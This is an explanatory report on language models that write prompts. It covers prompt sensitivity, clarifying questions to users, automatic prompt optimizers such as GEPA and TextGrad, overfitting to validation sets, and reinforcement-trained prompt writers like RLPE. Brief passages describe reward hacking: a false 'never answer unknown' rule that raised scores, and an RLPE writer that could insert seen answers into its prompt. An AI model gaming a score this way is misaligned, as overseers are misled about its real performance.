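# Language models that write prompts, for other models and for their own users

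## What it means for a language model to write a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on large amounts of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A prompt is the text given to the model. In everyday use, the word means the question or instruction a person types, but the glossary in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) also includes earlier conversation, retrieved documents and anything else the model should use for its next answer.

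Normally a person writes the prompt and a model receives it, but a model can also write one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to turn a long document into a slide deck. The chatbot could start on the slides immediately. It could instead write detailed instructions, including the number of slides and the points to cover, and give them to a second model that makes the slides. Or it could ask the user who the audience is.

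That last question, "Who is this for?", counts as a prompt because a prompt is any text meant to get a particular response from its recipient. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) classifies about 98% of the messages in its sample of ChatGPT conversations as directives, the linguistic term for utterances with which a speaker tries to influence what a listener does. The listener can be a person as well as a machine. In this report, the writer model is the model that composes a prompt, and the target model is a model that receives the prompt and does the task.

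### Why wording changes the result

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is the easiest place to see why wording matters, because it only continued text. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, pointed out that such a model gives weight to every way someone might have continued the prompt, including ways the user didn't intend. When the prompt was "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the most common failure was a second French sentence, because a passage that starts like that could easily continue in French. A bare layout, with the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, makes anything except a translation unlikely. On one version of GPT-3, this layout scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. OpenAI's own wording of the task scored 18.7, and only 27.9 even with ten solved examples added.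 Reynolds and McDonell ran only this one translation test because they lacked the budget and time for more.

Developers have since trained models to follow instructions, and a request for a translation now generally gets a translation. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), newer models may not need carefully crafted examples, but their behaviour can still shift with the phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that accuracy can differ by up to 76 points between prompt formats that mean the same thing.

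Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured this on eight openly available models of modest size. They had one model reword 500 problems from each of three standard tests and a second model remove the versions whose correct answer had changed, which left about twenty versions per problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% under at least one wording but only 38.2% under every wording, a harsh standard because one wrong answer among all the versions counts as failure.

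Some changes lowered accuracy a lot on their own, though. The worst was breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions, which made the models fail 48.9% of the problems they had previously got right. Phi-4 could add up the thickness of four books on a shelf, but when the same problem arrived as a series of questions, it replied that it had too little information. Some rewordings may have dropped information, because only another model checked for that, and no human checked the versions or the marking. If the result holds, it matters for machine-written prompts, because a model writing a prompt might split a request into smaller questions to tidy it.

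The model also usually receives more than the user's message. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before any user message and that the user typically does not see. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), the system prompt includes an instruction to suggest healthy recipes, so a user who types "What should I cook?" gets healthy suggestions without mentioning health. For the slide deck, a system prompt might set the template and house style.

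Real system prompts are long and mostly practical. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 of them from 62 vendors and found that those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. About 58% of the words in the whole collection concerned tools and procedures, and about 5% concerned safety policy. These shares are rough because the program that sorted the text correctly classified 35 of 48 sample passages, and because most of the documents are leaks or reconstructions that nobody can verify. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes some of its own, and its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) opens with facts about the company and its products "in case the person asks".

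Users now spell out less of what they want in their prompts. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the share explicitly naming the action the user wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points. More than half of the prompts came from the middle of a conversation, where earlier messages can supply what the prompt leaves out. When they don't, the model has to guess or ask the user.

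### Another model, the same model later, or a person

When the chatbot sends its instruction to a second model, that model may see the instruction and the document but nothing of the conversation. If the user mentioned that the slides are for the company's board and the instruction leaves this out, the second model has no way to recover it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, delegates work on these terms. As Anthropic's *Best practices* explains, it can hand research to subagents, helpers that run in separate contexts and report back summaries. (A context is all the text a model has available at one step.)

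A model can also write prompts for itself. Its output becomes part of the text from which it predicts what comes next, so an outline that the chatbot drafts first will steer the slides that follow. For larger programming jobs, Anthropic recommends that Claude write a specification in one session and that the user then start a new one to carry it out. The new session may run the same model, but it has only the specification to go on, much as a second model would. Anthropic therefore advises making the specification self-contained by naming the files involved, stating what is out of scope and ending with a test that the result works.

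A prompt's recipient can also be a person. A chatbot may ask the user who the audience is, suggest a next message for them to send, or tell them to find last year's figures.

One job can involve several recipients. In *Interrogatory LLM* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler describes how a model can interview a person about a planned feature and then write up the answers as context for another session, "perhaps with another model". Fowler adopted the programmer Harper Reed's rule that the model should ask only one question at a time, but found that the model needed frequent reminders to follow it.

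### From the metaprompt to questions for the user

Reynolds and McDonell observed in 2021 that prompts for one specific task often work much better than general ones but take people a long time to write. They proposed having the model write them from a metaprompt, a short general text that the model expands into a specific prompt when given a particular question. Their shortest example is the phrase "This problem asks us to". When the phrase follows a problem, the model completes it by stating what the problem demands, which then guides the solution. The word metaprompt now also covers plain instructions to write or revise a prompt, such as a request for a good brief for a model that makes slides.

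A more elaborate metaprompt described a fictional machine called the Expert Generator, which finds the person best qualified to answer a question. GPT-3 had to fill in the person's name and then answer in that person's voice. For a question about how to keep artificial general intelligence aligned with human aims, GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk. The choice, good or bad, would shape the rest of the output, because a model continues from its own words just as it does from words a person wrote.

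This is why Reynolds and McDonell warned that whenever a model contributes to its own prompt "there is a risk of derailment from the intended task". Their remedy was a template with blanks. The person fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in short passages, which gives it less room to stray. But a model can keep to the task and still get the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the problem was to find f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x, and the metaprompt proposed splitting it into steps. GPT-3 produced the steps but arrived at 27 instead of 81. Reynolds and McDonell gave worked examples of metaprompts but no scores for them, and they called for proper testing. Later work on automatic prompt search, in which a program tries many wordings and keeps the best, relied on such scores.

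Three years later the proposal was for models to prompt people. Teevan (2024), in *Microsoft’s chief scientist*, a commentary for Fortune by the holder of that post, Jaime Teevan, described the empty prompt box as a new version of the blank page. People do not know what to type, and the best way to phrase a request keeps changing as the models improve. Teevan predicted that computers "are going to start asking us questions", and named three roles for them:

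- As a clarifier, the AI asks for what a request leaves out. The slide deck is Teevan's own example, with "Who's your audience for this?" as one of the questions.
- As a provocateur, it challenges the user. While writing the article, Teevan asked a model for missed counterpoints, and it responded with a question about how AI's limitations might affect the questions it asks.
- As a conversation catalyst, it gives people something to discuss with each other. In a Microsoft Teams meeting, for instance, a ready-made suggestion has the model list the questions that are still unresolved.

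Teevan had products to promote, and wrote openly of helping to make the prediction come true. The part about the clarifier has come true. Claude Code now has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, and Anthropic recommends an interview of this kind before building any large feature. The user still has to ask for the interview, a request that prompting guides call the flipped interaction pattern. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the January 2026 document that sets out how the model should behave, goes a little further, saying that Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", whether or not anyone has invited questions.

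Some practitioners call the interview, in which the AI asks its questions first, "reverse prompting". The name is confusing because it can also mean working out from an AI's output what prompt could have produced it. Ministry of Testing's *Reverse prompting*, a glossary entry for software testers, lists both meanings. *PromptMN* (2026) uses the term in the second sense, where the user supplies the desired output and asks the model which prompt would most reliably reproduce it. With slides, the user would start from a deck somebody admires and end with a prompt for more like it. The interview begins before any deck exists, and it is the only one of the two methods in which the model prompts the user.

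### How a person differs from a model as recipient

Thakur and colleagues could give a model the same problem in twenty wordings because no attempt affected the next. People remember earlier questions, so once a user has answered one about the audience, nobody can ask it in better words as if for the first time. Researchers can show different wordings to different people, but they then need many people, and they learn what works on average and little about the particular user. Starting over is routine with a model. Claude Code lets its user clear a conversation or rewind it to an earlier point, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that each new session begins without the earlier conversation. Saved notes can carry over between sessions, so a full reset means removing those too. Automatic prompt search depends on this kind of reset.

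The wish for a slide deck is only the most visible of the user's interests. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes what a user asks for from the aim behind the request, the standards the user would never think to mention, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. These interests can conflict. A stream of easy questions might keep someone engaged with the chatbot without helping to finish the deck, and the constitution warns against fostering engagement or reliance that does not serve the person.

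Models sometimes refuse a request, mostly because their developers have trained them to refuse requests of that type. A user can ignore a model's question, answer only part of it or close the window for any reason.

Finally, prompts written for models and prompts written for users can differ in who judges the result. If the task is a mathematics problem, a program can compare the target model's output with the correct answer. A slide deck can be judged only by what the user wants it to achieve. ABA Journal's *The Curiosity Prompt*, which recommends that lawyers have a model interview them before it drafts anything, notes that the lawyer "remains the source of all material facts and guiding constraints". The person who receives the prompt therefore also sets the standard for judging the result, and the prompt can change that standard. A user who hadn't thought about the audience until the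 chatbot asked may settle on the board because of the question, then write the next request and judge the slides with the board in mind. This is a small instance of the user loop, in which a model's output changes the user and the user's next prompt changes the model's output.

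## Searching for a better prompt with examples and a score

Suppose a bank has chosen a model to sort customers' messages by what each customer needs, such as a replacement card or a refund. The bank has a few hundred old messages that staff have sorted correctly, but it still needs a good prompt. An employee could write one, try it on the old messages, read the mistakes and revise. A prompt optimizer automates this work. A writer model proposes prompts, the target model tries them on the examples, and a score function rates the answers numerically. The optimizer uses these scores to choose which prompts to keep. It trains neither model, whereas methods such as RLPE train the writer model.

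The aim has an exact form:

p* = argmax over p of E[ s(M(p, x), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a customer's message, and y is the correct answer for it. M(p, x) is the target model's output given prompt p and input x. The score function s might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, here the average score over all the inputs the task could bring, and p* is the prompt with the highest average.

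Nobody can compute that average, because it includes messages that customers have not yet sent. An optimizer instead uses the average over the examples it has, which is a rough estimate when there are few. With 16 examples, each extra correct answer raises the score by 6.25 points, so one lucky answer can put a worse prompt ahead of a better one. No formula turns a prompt into a better one, so the optimizer has to try different wordings and score them. Optimizers differ mainly in how they choose what to try next.

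### Proposing many prompts and keeping the best

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, framed the problem this way and built Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) to solve it. APE gives the writer model a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced those outputs. It collects 50 candidate instructions by default, then tests each one with the target model on a small random subset of the examples. APE drops the low-scoring candidates, tests the rest on more examples, and repeats this until only a few are left to test on the full set, so it uses little compute on bad prompts.

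Zhou and colleagues compared two score functions. One counts correct answers, and the other uses the probability that the target model assigns to the correct answer, which they expected to be better at telling weak prompts apart. Counting correct answers predicted accuracy on new examples better, so APE uses that.

"Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers" tested APE on 24 short language tasks, such as forming plurals and finding rhymes, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the target model. The interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 0.810 for APE's prompts and 0.749 for prompts written by people. The human prompts came from an existing dataset whose makers had checked them for correctness, which is less demanding than tuning them by trial on the target model, as APE did with its own. The selection step helped, since an earlier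 method that took the writer model's guess without testing it scored lower on every task.

APE can also repeat its search by asking the writer model for variations on the best prompts so far. This raised the general quality of the candidates, but the top prompt tended to stay the same, and the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore left the step out by default.

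OPRO, short for Optimization by Prompting, gave the writer model more information. According to *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the earlier prompts with their scores and uses them to propose the next prompt. But a score of 60%, for example, still doesn't show which answers were wrong or why.

### GEPA: reading the attempts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, had the writer model read the traces themselves. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) can improve systems made of several modules, each with its own prompt. One system in their tests answers questions from Wikipedia. It searches, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query to fill the gaps, and then answers. GEPA starts with simple prompts for all the modules and repeats these steps:

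1. It picks a parent, one of the versions of the system found so far.
2. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three training examples and records what each module received and produced. The score function returns written feedback along with the number. For the Wikipedia system, the feedback lists the relevant documents that the searches missed.
3. It takes one module, in rotation, and gives the writer model that module's prompt, the traces and the feedback. The writer model works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
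4. It runs the changed system on the same three examples and discards the change unless the average score rises.
5. If the score does rise, it runs the new version on the whole validation set, a separate group of examples for comparing candidates, and adds the version to the pool of possible parents.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the validation set.

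Prompts can change a great deal during the search. The module that writes the second query began with the prompt "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The version GEPA found for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, is more than a page long. It explains that the missing documents often concern something that is in the summary but not in the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should target the region. The metaprompt encourages such detail by instructing the writer model to include niche facts about the task that the target model might otherwise lack.

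The choice of parent in step 1 is where the Pareto part of the name comes in. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores on four validation tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C never scores higher than A and scores lower on task 2, so A "dominates" C and GEPA drops C. Of the remaining two, A scores higher on tasks 1 and 2, and B scores higher on task 3. They tie at zero on task 4, which counts for both. GEPA picks the parent at random in proportion to these counts, so A, with three tasks, has a 60% chance and B, with two, has 40%. A greedy search would always pick A, which has the higher average, and would never build on whatever in B's wording solved task 3.

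The rule for choosing parents made a large difference in the tests by Agrawal and colleagues. They ran GEPA on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and changed only that rule. Always taking the best version raised the average score by 6.05 points over the starting prompts. Choosing parents from a pool of the top four raised it by 5.11 points, and Pareto selection raised it by 12.44.

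The main comparison tested GEPA against two other methods on six benchmarks. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimizer that proposes instructions and worked examples and uses a statistical model of earlier scores to decide which combinations to try. With Qwen3 8B, the starting prompts averaged 45.23, MIPROv2 reached 47.84, GRPO 48.91 and GEPA 54.85. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including scoring. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

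GRPO beat GEPA on one benchmark, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, by 38 to 32. The main comparison also used a variant of GRPO that trains only a small add-on to the model, although a check with full training on one task showed a similar gap. With GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights OpenAI does not release, the starting prompts averaged 53.03. MIPROv2 raised the average to 58.67 and GEPA raised it to 65.22, using about the same number of rollouts. The GEPA runs on this model cost $86 in total.

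Gains were less uniform in a replication the following year. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take several documents to answer, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues had gained 20 and 31 points on HotpotQA. A likely reason is that their system had to find its own documents, with feedback about the ones it missed, while the replication supplied the paragraphs with each question, which left much less for a better prompt to improve.

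### Does written criticism work like a gradient?

Other methods use written feedback in a similar way to GEPA and call it a "textual gradient". In neural network training, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the error would change as each weight changes. Developers calculate it with the chain rule of calculus, working back from the output through every layer. ProTeGi, a 2023 optimizer, applied the analogy to prompts, and TextGrad extended it to systems with several steps.

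*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as three requests to a model. The model first describes how an answer should change to get a better evaluation. It then describes how the prompt should change to improve the answers in that way, a step that corresponds to the chain rule. Finally, it writes a new prompt that follows this advice. In a system with several modules, TextGrad passes the criticism backwards from each module to the one before it, with a model call at each.

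TextGrad improves prompts. In the GPT-4.1 Mini comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, it averaged 59.14, slightly above MIPROv2. The dispute is about why it works. If TextGrad's criticism worked like a gradient, criticism based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse, just as training a network on wrong labels teaches it wrong answers.

Melcer and colleagues tested this by putting false "correct answers" into the feedback. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target model, accuracy did not drop significantly on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, or arithmetic with invented operators. They also ran the optimizer for 100 steps on the same 30 training examples. A network trained this way would start to memorise the examples, but accuracy on them was about the same after 100 steps as after ten. When the labels were consistently false, the prompts never led the model to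 produce the false answers. The three-request procedure beat a single request for a better prompt only on the liar puzzles, and only when each new prompt replaced the old one without a validation check.

These results all come from one model. With validation, Melcer and colleagues could run each configuration only five times, which gave a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. The evidence against the gradient therefore comes mostly from the configurations without validation, which had 30 runs each and a 79% chance of detecting an effect that large.

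Their explanation is that the feedback mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the limit, and seldom anything specific to one question. The most successful prompt for the liar puzzles fits this. It insisted that every puzzle has a definite solution and that the model should never settle for "unknown". This is false, since some of the puzzles can't be solved. The rule entered the prompt after another model, acting as critic, got a puzzle wrong. It raised the score anyway, because the target model usually answered "unknown" when it had given up too early. (A high score from a false rule is also a warning about reward hacking.)

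So the gradient describes the process poorly, but reading the target model's attempts can still help. On both the liar puzzles and the arithmetic, prompts based on those attempts beat prompts from a model that was only told to improve the wording. On the liar puzzles without validation, leaving the correct answers out of the feedback hurt performance, but giving false answers did not. Perhaps any stated answer, even a false one, gives the writer model a mistake to look for.

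Melcer and colleagues note that scores rose over many steps in the original OPRO experiments, which used earlier models. Scores in their own runs levelled off quickly, and they suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt on the first attempt.

### Letting an agent run the search

If most of the improvement comes from a capable model reading failures, the program around it may matter less. In GEPA, that program is fixed and decides which version of the prompt to change, what to test and when to validate. In 2026 two groups removed much of it and gave those decisions to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools.

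*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReASearch, a system whose agent can draw training examples, run a prompt on them, read the full attempts, write small programs to look for patterns in the errors, and keep notes on what has worked. The agent can also send a prompt for validation, but it sees only the overall accuracy. If it saw the individual validation examples, it could tailor the prompt to them. At the end, the agent chooses a prompt based on the whole history, and it may not choose the one with the highest validation score.

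ReASearch and GEPA used the same writer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same number of calls to the target models. These are the average test scores over three runs:

| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.00 | 50.67 | 52.00 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 81.20 | 82.11 | 83.40 |
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 63.00 | 65.80 | 67.60 |
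| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (software tasks) | 35.56 | 42.22 | 53.33 |

The agent led on every task, but its lead over GEPA was under two points on three of them. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 1.33-point lead there amounts to less than half a problem. The 11-point lead on Terminal-Bench is harder to attribute to chance.

Dumitrescu and colleagues simplified the search further with ReAPO, an agent that keeps no pool of candidate prompts and uses no validation set. It runs the current prompt on the whole training set, studies up to 15 of the worst results and rewrites the prompt. If the score falls by more than noise would explain, it goes back to the previous version. After five or six rounds, it returns the prompt with the best training score.

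With GPT-4.1 Mini as both writer and target, ReAPO's prompt scored 68.5% on HotpotQA, against 39.3% for the starting prompt. On five of six public benchmarks, ReAPO matched GEPA or did slightly better, mostly by margins too small to tell from noise. GEPA scored higher on PUPA, a test of answering users' requests without leaking private details, by 93.0 to 91.4. ReAPO needed 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts, and the six optimizations cost $17.4 in total, against $64.5 for GEPA. Dumitrescu and colleagues, who all work for UiPath, a company that sells agent products, made the comparison by scoring the prompts that GEPA's developers had published, without running GEPA again.

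They also tried five business tasks, with GPT-5 as both writer and target. ReAPO raised the score for scheduling meetings from 44.0% to 85.9%, while GEPA reached 70.0%. On questions about products, ReAPO raised the score from 83.7% to 92.6%, while GEPA's prompt lowered it to 73.3%. But on looking up insurance claims, GEPA scored 90.3% and ReAPO only 80.2%. An early ReAPO rewrite told the target model to give its answer as plain text, when the system accepted answers only through a submission tool. ReAPO builds every prompt on the one before, so all the later versions repeated the mistake. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, so it could have gone back to another parent.

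Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested when reading the attempts matters, by taking away the agent's tools for examining individual results and leaving it only the overall score. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the writer, the search on HotpotQA found nothing better than the starting prompt. With GPT-5 as the writer, the loss on the public benchmarks was at most about two points, perhaps because GPT-5 had already learned those kinds of task well. On meeting scheduling, however, even GPT-5 needed the individual results. Its prompt scored 71.1% with the full tools but only 36.1% with the overall score alone, which was worse than the starting prompt. (These figures differ from the earlier ones because the target here was GPT-4.1 Mini.) Sorting messages by the bank's own rules is probably more like the meeting task than like HotpotQA.

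### Splitting the examples, setting the budget and stopping

The bank should divide its sorted messages into training, validation and test examples. The writer model may read the training examples and the target model's mistakes on them. The bank uses the validation examples to choose between prompts. It keeps the test examples out of the search and uses them once, to measure the chosen prompt. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 examples for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

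The test examples need to be kept separate from those used to choose the prompt, even when the target model's weights never change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt by its score is enough to introduce bias. The prompt that scores highest on a set of examples probably does so partly by luck. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) calls this context overfitting, though it is more commonly called the winner's curse, and gives the example of someone who compares 64 prompt recipes on the same validation questions and deploys the one with the highest score.

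Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large the effect can be. They ran GEPA with validation sets of different sizes, then scored the resulting prompts on 600 examples the search had never used. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, a set of customers' messages to a bank, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real one 1.2. With 256 validation examples, the apparent and real gains were within 3 points of each other.

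Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the gain that luck alone would produce if none of the new prompts were any better than the old one:

expected false gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of validation examples, k is the number of prompts compared on them, and σ is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between the new and old prompts' scores. In their HotpotQA run with DeepSeek, GEPA compared 9 prompts on 100 examples and σ was 0.181, so the formula gives 3.8 points. The winning prompt's apparent gain was only 1.3 points, and it did slightly worse than the starting prompt on the test set. On MATH-500 the formula gave 3.4 points, the apparent gain was 6.0, and the improvement held up on the test set.

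By this formula, which is only a guide, using four times as many examples halves the false gain, while trying more prompts increases it slowly. Hu and Tang point out that the term √(2 ln k) is accurate only for large k, and that for four prompts it gives 1.67 when the correct value is about 1.03. A gain well above the formula's figure can also be false. In one run by Giummarra and colleagues, another optimizer, SkillOpt, gained 15.6 points on the validation set but lost 3.2 on the test set.

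More validation examples make the reported score more accurate, but they don't always lead to a better prompt, because they leave fewer rollouts for trying new prompts. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA 2,250 rollouts, it could try 91 versions of the prompt with 16 validation examples but only 9 with 256. The real gains on TREC were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. MIPROv2 tries a similar set of prompts whatever the size of the validation set, and it gained 11.4 points with the larger set, compared with 5.8 with the smaller one.

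Validation takes most of GEPA's rollouts, so validating less is the obvious way to reduce them. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) first build a pool of 100 prompts, adding each new prompt if it beats its parent on a few training examples. They then run only 20 of these on the full validation set, chosen either at random or by a small neural network that predicts which prompts will score well. At least one of these two selection methods had the best result in seven of ten comparisons with other methods, including a GEPA setup that used 30 full validations. Neither was consistently better, so random choice is a reasonable place to start.

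The search can usually stop early. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where models rewrote their own instructions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the task and model. With Qwen3.5-4B, a more recent small model, the first round produced about 90% or more of the final gain. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they resampled prompts in 2022, and the runs by Melcer and colleagues also levelled off quickly. A few rounds without a clear improvement on the validation set are a good reason to stop.

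Sometimes, though, the search stalls because the training examples no longer reveal new mistakes. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a system called Forge that writes new examples when this happens. In one case, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers but missed one because it read only the first page of results. Forge recorded the general mistake, reading an incomplete list, and can use such records to generate tasks that test for the same mistake in other settings. Another model checks each new task before Forge adds it to the training examples. Across eight benchmarks, Forge scored 16.52 points above the starting prompts on average, and between 4.92 and 8.82 points above the other optimizers.

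The original prompt may also have been good enough. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) tested an optimizer that rewrites prompts based on errors, using GPT-4o-mini on six tasks. The plain prompts averaged 74.5% and the optimized ones between 74.0% and 74.25%. Using the same examples differently worked better. When the prompt for each question included the five most similar solved examples from a collection of 300, the average was 78.33%, although the differences between the best methods on each task were not statistically significant. The bank could easily try putting a few similar sorted messages in the prompt before any search.

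Whatever it tries, the bank should compare the starting prompt with the final one on the test messages. Hu and Tang found that even 64 fresh examples removed the average bias, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. If the bank's two prompts disagreed as often as prompts did in their experiments, the gain measured on 200 test messages would have a standard error of roughly 1 to 3 points, so a two-point improvement could easily be luck.

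## Training a model to write prompts

A search has to start again with every new task. If the bank later wants a prompt for sorting complaints, the optimizer has to propose and test new wordings, and its writer model is no better at writing prompts than it was the first time. Some researchers therefore train the writer model.

Researchers can train a model to write prompts with reinforcement learning. The writer model produces several prompts, the target model answers some questions using each one, and the target's score becomes the writer's reward. Only the writer's weights change, so the target can be a commercial model that the researchers can access only through a paid service. They also need no examples of good prompts, because they judge each prompt by the target's score.

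A good score doesn't guarantee a readable prompt, though. Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *PRewrite* that an earlier system, RLPrompt, often produced gibberish. They started with a more capable language model and penalized it for moving too far from its original behaviour, and its prompts stayed readable.

### Writing from a description or from examples

PRewrite's writer is trained on a single task and receives only a starting instruction and a general metaprompt to improve it. PRewrite raised the accuracy of its target model, Google's PaLM 2-S, on grade-school mathematics from 29.9% to 53.6%. It gained 0.3 points on judging whether a text is positive or negative, where the starting prompt already scored 96.3%. One of its mathematics prompts was "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION." No solution exists yet, so the target model has to write out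 the steps itself. PRL, a later system (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025), can also invent solved examples to put in the prompt.

A prompt-writing model trained on one task has to be trained again for the next. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the model on 3,430 text-classification datasets, so that it can read a few examples of a new task and write the instruction in one attempt. The paper tested it on 90 new datasets using F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, both wrote the instructions from 20 examples and followed them, training raised the score from 0.343 to 0.433. Putting 100 labelled examples directly in the prompt scored 0.430 but made the prompt almost 13 times as long.

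GEPA reached only 0.299 with 100 examples, perhaps because the small model was poor at analysing its own mistakes. Prompt-MII needed one model call to write its instruction, while GEPA needed 150. This kind of writer would suit the bank's text-sorting task, but more examples don't always help it. With Qwen2.5 7B and 100 examples, its instruction scored 0.424, while using the examples themselves scored 0.482.

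### Advising on every query

The writer can give the target model separate advice on each query instead of one prompt for the whole task. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models to do this. In one test, the writer had to learn from the reward alone how long a review each user wanted. One user, Matei, wanted ten words. Before training, the writer advised 500 to 600 words for Matei's review of *Frankenstein*, and afterwards it advised about 8 to 10. With 100 such users, the target model scored 0.62 on its own, 0.63 with a single prompt listing everyone's preferred length, and 0.85 with the trained writer's advice.

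Advice from an untrained writer model can lower the target model's score. On a tax calculation task, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with advice from the untrained writer and 76.8% with advice from the trained one. The same trained writer raised GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test had only 25 cases. On MATH-500, training brought no significant gain, and Asawa and colleagues concluded that the small writer had no useful information to add.

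*Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to send a large model several prompts in turn, read each reply and then write the final answer itself. With GPT-4o-mini as the large model, the average F1 over eight datasets rose from 34.36 to 42.45, but stronger models gained less. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), the prompt-writing model divides a query into subtasks and assigns them to several larger models.

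The writer has to run on every query, which adds cost and delay. Asawa and colleagues considered letting the target model request advice only when it was stuck, but found that leading models rarely requested it.

### RLPE: reading ten attempts and writing one prompt

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, wanted a writer that sees the target model's mistakes but doesn't have to run on every query. Theirs is Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and its target in training is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. RLPE stands for Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering. One round of training works as follows:

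1. The target model answers ten questions with a plain prompt.
2. The writer reads the ten traces, which include the target's reasoning, its final reply, whether that was correct, and the right answer.
3. The writer produces eight alternative prompts from these traces. Each has to work for every question in the benchmark.
4. The target model answers the same ten questions again with each prompt, and its accuracy is the reward.
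5. Training makes the writer more likely to produce prompts like those that beat the average of the eight.

The reward for a prompt p is:

reward(p) = (1/10) × Σ E[R(q, y′)]

The sum runs over the ten questions q. The target's new answer is y′, and R is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the writer breaks the required format, the reward is −0.1, which is lower than the reward when the target gets all ten questions wrong.

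The formula allows reward hacking, because the writer has seen the right answers to these ten questions and could put them in the prompt. Including those answers wouldn't help on the separate test questions, so it can't explain the gains there.

Training also needs questions on which the prompt's wording affects the score. If all eight prompts get the same score, training can't favor any of them. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a set of strong prompts and a set of weak ones on the training questions five or six times. They kept a question only if the target answered it correctly more often with the strong prompts. This removed up to half the questions in some benchmarks, including all those that the target always or never got right. They did not filter the test questions.

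Each training run took 9 to 14 hours on five graphics processors. One of the resulting prompts, for hard reasoning problems, includes this rule:

> You are strictly forbidden from using words or phrases indicating uncertainty.

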